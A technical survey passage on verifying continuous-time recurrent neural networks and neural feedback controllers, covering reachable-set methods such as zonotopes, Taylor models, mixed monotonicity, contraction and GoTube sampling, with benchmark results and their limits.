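Zonotopes work less well when a neuron changes phase. The part of a zonotope on one side of the plane x1 = 0 is generally not a zonotope, so splitting on a phase requires another enclosure. The linear band from the previous section avoids the split, but its error adds one generator per undecided neuron at each step. Ten undecided neurons over 1,000 steps would add 10,000 generators, so tools merge generators, which makes the set somewhat larger.

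A *Taylor model* describes the current state as a polynomial in the starting state, plus an interval that bounds the remaining error, so it can represent a set that becomes curved over time. The neuron in the previous section that starts at −s ends at 1 − ln(1 + s). For s between 0 and 0.2, the linear approximation 1 − s has an error of at most 0.018, and the quadratic 1 − s + s²/2 has an error of at most 0.0024. However, a tool cannot obtain this polynomial by differentiating through the phase change, because the ReLU has no derivative there. It has to treat the two phases separately.

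The number of terms is another limit. A polynomial of degree 5 has up to 21 terms in two variables and up to 20,349 in sixteen, and each state needs its own polynomial. *Polynomial zonotopes*, which the tool CORA uses, can also represent curved sets, by multiplying coefficients together.

### Intervals from mixed monotonicity

Boxes need only two numbers per state. A method based on *mixed monotonicity* computes how these numbers change over time by solving one differential equation with twice as many states. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use it for machines with feed-forward controllers, but it is especially simple for a CTRNN. A ReLU never decreases, so the sign of each weight determines which bound to use. With lower bounds l1 and l2 and upper bounds u1 and u2, the rotating network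 gives

l1' = −l1 + ReLU(l1) − ReLU(u2) + 2

u1' = −u1 + ReLU(u1) − ReLU(l2) + 2

l2' = −l2 + ReLU(l1) + ReLU(l2) − 2

u2' = −u2 + ReLU(u1) + ReLU(u2) − 2.

One trajectory of this system bounds all trajectories of the original, without any relaxation or choice of phases. A strict proof must still bound the numerical error in that trajectory.

The method is fast but does not avoid the wrapping effect. While all four bounds are positive, each range widens at a rate equal to the other's width. The sides of a square therefore grow as e^t, or by a factor of 535 in one turn, which is the same factor that upright boxes approach as the number of steps increases. The method works much better when each neuron's decay outweighs the influence of the other neurons, and such networks also satisfy a contraction condition.

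### Contraction

A system is *contracting* if the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks at least exponentially. For a CTRNN, a condition on the weights can establish this for all time without computing a reachable set. *On the control of recurrent neural networks using constant inputs* (2024) gives a simple condition that requires the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, to be smaller than the slowest neuron's decay rate. That rate is 1 in the networks considered here.

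The paper's main results assume smooth activations, but the ReLU case follows directly. A ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs. If two trajectories are at distance r, the term W ReLU(x) can therefore push them apart at a rate of at most ‖W‖r, while the decay term brings them together at rate r. So

r(t) ≤ r(0) e^(−(1 − ‖W‖)t).

Take the network

x1' = −x1 − ½ ReLU(x2) + 5/2

x2' = −x2 + ½ ReLU(x1).

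Here ‖W‖ = ½, and the network is at rest at (2, 1). Every trajectory that starts within distance 1 of this point stays within distance 1, and after 4.6 time units it stays within 0.1, so none of these trajectories can reach x1 ≥ 3.1. The argument holds in every phase, so phase changes need no special treatment.

The norm condition is often too strict, since it counts a neuron's inhibition of itself as harmful. A *matrix measure* avoids this. It bounds the exponential growth rate of solutions of e' = Ae and, unlike a norm, can be negative. According to *Matrix Measure Flows* (2022), a system is contracting if some matrix measure of its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the vector field, is negative everywhere. If we measure distance by the largest difference in any neuron, the condition for a ReLU network becomes

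max(Wii, 0) + Σ |Wij| < 1 for every neuron i,

where the sum runs over the other neurons j. With −2 on the diagonal of W and ½ elsewhere, a two-neuron network satisfies this condition, although its spectral norm is 2.5. Under the same condition, the boxes from mixed monotonicity shrink too.

Measuring the neurons in different units can also help. If neuron 2 influences neuron 1 with weight 4, and neuron 1 influences neuron 2 with weight 0.1, the first row fails. Measuring neuron 1 in units six times as large changes the weights to 0.67 and 0.6, and both rows pass. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks* (Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo, 2021) gives a linear program that finds the best units and the contraction rate for several classes of network.

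The rotating network is not contracting in any choice of units, because trajectories on different circles never approach each other. A network that must store information indefinitely cannot be contracting either. To store one bit, it needs two states in which it can remain, and trajectories that end in different states stay apart.

Matrix measures can still be useful in such cases. While both neurons of the rotating network are on, its matrix measure for Euclidean distance is 0. This proves that a ball around one trajectory keeps its radius, which the Lipschitz constant could not show.

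### Sampling with GoTube

*GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) replaces the proof with a statistical guarantee. It starts with a ball of initial states, samples points on the ball's surface and computes their trajectories with a numerical solver. Sampling the surface is enough because the flow maps the boundary of a set to the boundary of its image. At each chosen time, GoTube finds the largest distance m between a sample and the trajectory from the centre, then returns a ball of radius μm, where μ is a tightness factor such as 1.1.

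To justify the factor, GoTube estimates how much of the surface the samples cover. Each sample gets a cap of radius ρ from the equation

λρ + Δρ² = μm − d.

Here d is the sample's own distance from the centre trajectory, λ measures how strongly the flow stretches small differences near the sample, and Δ is a statistical estimate of how quickly λ varies. For μ = 1.1, m = 1, d = 0.9, λ = 2 and Δ = 10, the cap has radius 0.073. GoTube adds samples until the caps cover enough of the surface to reach the desired confidence.

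A 99% confidence level covers only the random sampling. It does not mean that 99% of starting states are safe, and it does not include the numerical solver's error. The convergence theorem applies to each time separately, so it gives no joint confidence for hundreds of balls and no bound on the states at times between them.

GoTube avoids the wrapping effect because it follows each sample separately instead of enclosing one set after another. It builds on *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, which proposed a related method with a more conservative bound on the stretching. Gruenbacher and colleagues implemented that earlier method and found it too slow even for a simple car model. However, the number of samples GoTube needs to cover a surface grows quickly with the number of states.

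### Experiments on continuous-time networks

*Verification of Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks (Benchmark Proposal)* (Musau and Johnson, 2018) presents two test networks with five tanh neurons each. One imitates a system whose trajectories all approach the origin, and the other imitates a pendulum driven by an external force. Neither Flow\*, which uses Taylor models, nor C2E2, which generalises from simulations, could compute reachable sets for either network.

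The first network has a time constant of 1,000,000, so the decay term is almost zero. Its design links three hidden neurons to two outputs, and deviations from this link decay at a rate of only one millionth. Contraction therefore cannot give a useful guarantee. The weights printed in the paper also seem to contain misprints. Five of the six entries in one matrix repeat entries of another, and with these values some trajectories near the origin would move away from it roughly as e^(1.1t). Anyone rebuilding the benchmark should use the published model files.

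Four years later, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues computed reachable sets for this network with NNVODE, their extension of the verifier NNV. They compared it with three other tools and limited each run to two hours.

| Network | States | Horizon | NNVODE | JuliaReach | GoTube | Flow\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | 10 s | 46–47 s | 42–59 s | 106–107 s | Timeout |
| Musau and Johnson's first network | 5 | 10 s | 7.5 s | 28.4 s | 140 s | Timeout |
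| Cart and pole with a continuous-time controller | 4, plus the controller's | 2 s | 835 s | 35.5 s | 3,066 s | Timeout |

NNVODE uses zonotopes for the nonlinear networks, and JuliaReach uses Taylor models. GoTube usually produced the largest sets, but Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran it with μ = 1.5, which makes every ball at least 50% wider than the samples require. They tried only three to five settings per benchmark and acknowledge that they were not experts on every tool.

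Run time rose steeply with the number of states. For models of a damped oscillator with two, three and four states, the fastest zonotope method took 34, 146 and 441 seconds to cover one second of simulated time. Polynomial zonotopes with fixed settings took 202 and 1,574 seconds for the first two models and timed out on the third. Linear differential equations are far easier. NNVODE took 18 to 29 minutes per image on a digit classifier containing a linear neural ODE with 2,704 states. A CTRNN is linear only while no neuron changes phase. The nonlinear models in the main comparison used tanh, so these experiments do not show how well the tools handle frequent ReLU phase changes.

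*Lagrangian Reachtubes* (2020) introduced the cart-and-pole network and the deterministic tool LRT-NG. With a neural ODE as the controller, the deterministic tools Flow\* and CAPD could not go beyond 0.135 seconds. Gruenbacher and colleagues later tested longer horizons, including with a *liquid time-constant network*, a CTRNN in which each neuron's response speed depends on its input. The table gives the volume of the enclosing sets, with GoTube's computed at 95% confidence.

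| Controller | Horizon | Flow\*, CAPD and LRT | LRT-NG | GoTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRNN | 1 s | Blow-up | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ | 8.8 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| CTRNN | 10 s | Blow-up | Blow-up | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Liquid network | 0.35 s | Blow-up | 4.5 × 10⁻³³ | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ |
| Liquid network | 10 s | Blow-up | Blow-up | 8.7 × 10⁻²¹ |

These runs had a limit of one hour on a machine with a GPU. Gruenbacher and colleagues did not test JuliaReach or CORA, so the runs do not show that every deterministic method fails on such networks. In the comparison by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, JuliaReach computed reachable sets for two seconds of the cart and pole's motion in 35.5 seconds, with a deterministic guarantee.

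The largest CTRNN that Gruenbacher and colleagues tested had 16 states, and the other tools could not handle it over the two-second horizon. The volume of GoTube's tightest set is 2.1 × 10⁻³ in the paper's text but 2.1 × 10⁻³⁸ in a figure caption. A 16-dimensional ball would have a radius of about 0.74 at the first volume and about 0.005 at the second. The larger ball could be too wide to prove anything useful about a neuron whose values lie between −1 and 1.

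### Feed-forward controllers in ARCH-COMP

Many published results concern a feed-forward network that controls a machine moving in continuous time, rather than a network that itself runs in continuous time. The network reads the machine's state at fixed intervals, and its output stays constant until the next reading. A feed-forward verifier can therefore bound the output at each reading, and a reachable-set method can bound the machine's state between readings.

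*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results for such systems, from four tools on 12 benchmarks, some of which contain several instances.

| Tool | Enclosure of the machine's states | Proved | Disproved | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | Taylor models | 11 | 4 | 2 |
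| immrax | Intervals and polytopes | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The tools report different selections of instances, so the counts are not a ranking. For immrax, the results table lists the attitude-control property as disproved, but the text describes it as verified.

The tools can handle many small systems quickly. All four took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds to prove that a car with adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds. CORA and CROWN-Reach also proved that a quadrotor with 12 state variables reaches its target height and stays there. CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach, which divided the starting set into 1,024 parts, took 58 minutes.

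The spacecraft-docking benchmark remains unsolved. The cart-and-pole benchmark is hard because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA proved the property only after reducing the starting range of each of the four states to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the original starting volume. The results table still lists the instance as verified. The set of solved instances has hardly changed since 2025.

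For the single pendulum, whether the property holds depends on how often the controller acts. Three tools proved the property for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. immrax models a different system, in which the same network acts continuously, and a simulation of that system violates the property.

None of these results covers a network with its own continuous dynamics. In the steered-vehicle benchmark, the controller has 500 hidden neurons, but the differential equation has only four states. If the controller were a CTRNN with 500 neurons, the equation would have 504 states. Even the continuous controller that ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues studied adds no states, because it has no memory.

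### Blow-ups, unknown answers and gaps in time

Failure is easiest to recognise when the enclosure becomes infinite or the tool returns NaN values. The problem usually begins earlier, when the enclosure widens while simulated trajectories stay close together. Sasaki and colleagues report this for CORA on the docking benchmark, where the simulations look stable but the reachable set "explodes". Enclosures computed before the blow-up remain valid, so a user may still have a proof for a shorter time horizon.

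An "unknown" answer often means the enclosure overlaps the unsafe region. Dividing the starting set can help, but it may take an impractical number of parts. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor property only with the starting range in each of six dimensions cut to one hundredth of its original length. Covering the original set would take 10¹² boxes of that size.

To prove that a system is unsafe, a tool must find an actual trajectory that enters the unsafe region. CORA first looks for one with random simulations, then encloses that trajectory to ensure that the violation is not a numerical error. If it finds no violation and its enclosure of all reachable states is too large to rule one out, the user doesn't learn whether the system is safe.

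It is harder to notice that a guarantee holds only at sampled times, because the output looks like a complete tube. Suppose the rotating network starts at (3, 2) and a tool checks it every quarter turn. At those times, x1 + x2 is 5, 5, 3 and 3, but halfway through the first quarter turn it is 5.41, so the checks miss an unsafe region x1 + x2 ≥ 5.3. Widening each set by the largest possible speed times half the time between checks closes such gaps, but the bound on the speed must also hold between checks.

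These methods are generally sound but not complete, although statistical ones such as GoTube are not strictly sound either. A user may have to reject a safe network or spend more time on smaller sets, shorter steps and higher-order polynomials, which may still not settle the question. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that reachability is NP-complete even for certain discretised neural ODEs in only five dimensions, if the time bound is a number of steps written in unary (one mark per step). If the bound is written in binary, a short description can stand for exponentially many steps, and the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP. Without a time bound, it is undecidable.

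A user who can retrain the network can also make it easier to verify. In the ARCH-COMP navigation task, CORA needed 412 seconds for a controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of inputs. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) builds the network as a difference of two increasing functions, so that two forward passes give an enclosure of its outputs, and training directly reduces the size of that enclosure. The enclosure is still somewhat loose if the function both rises and falls. For |x| on [−1, 1], the smallest enclosure of this kind has width 2, although the actual range has width 1.
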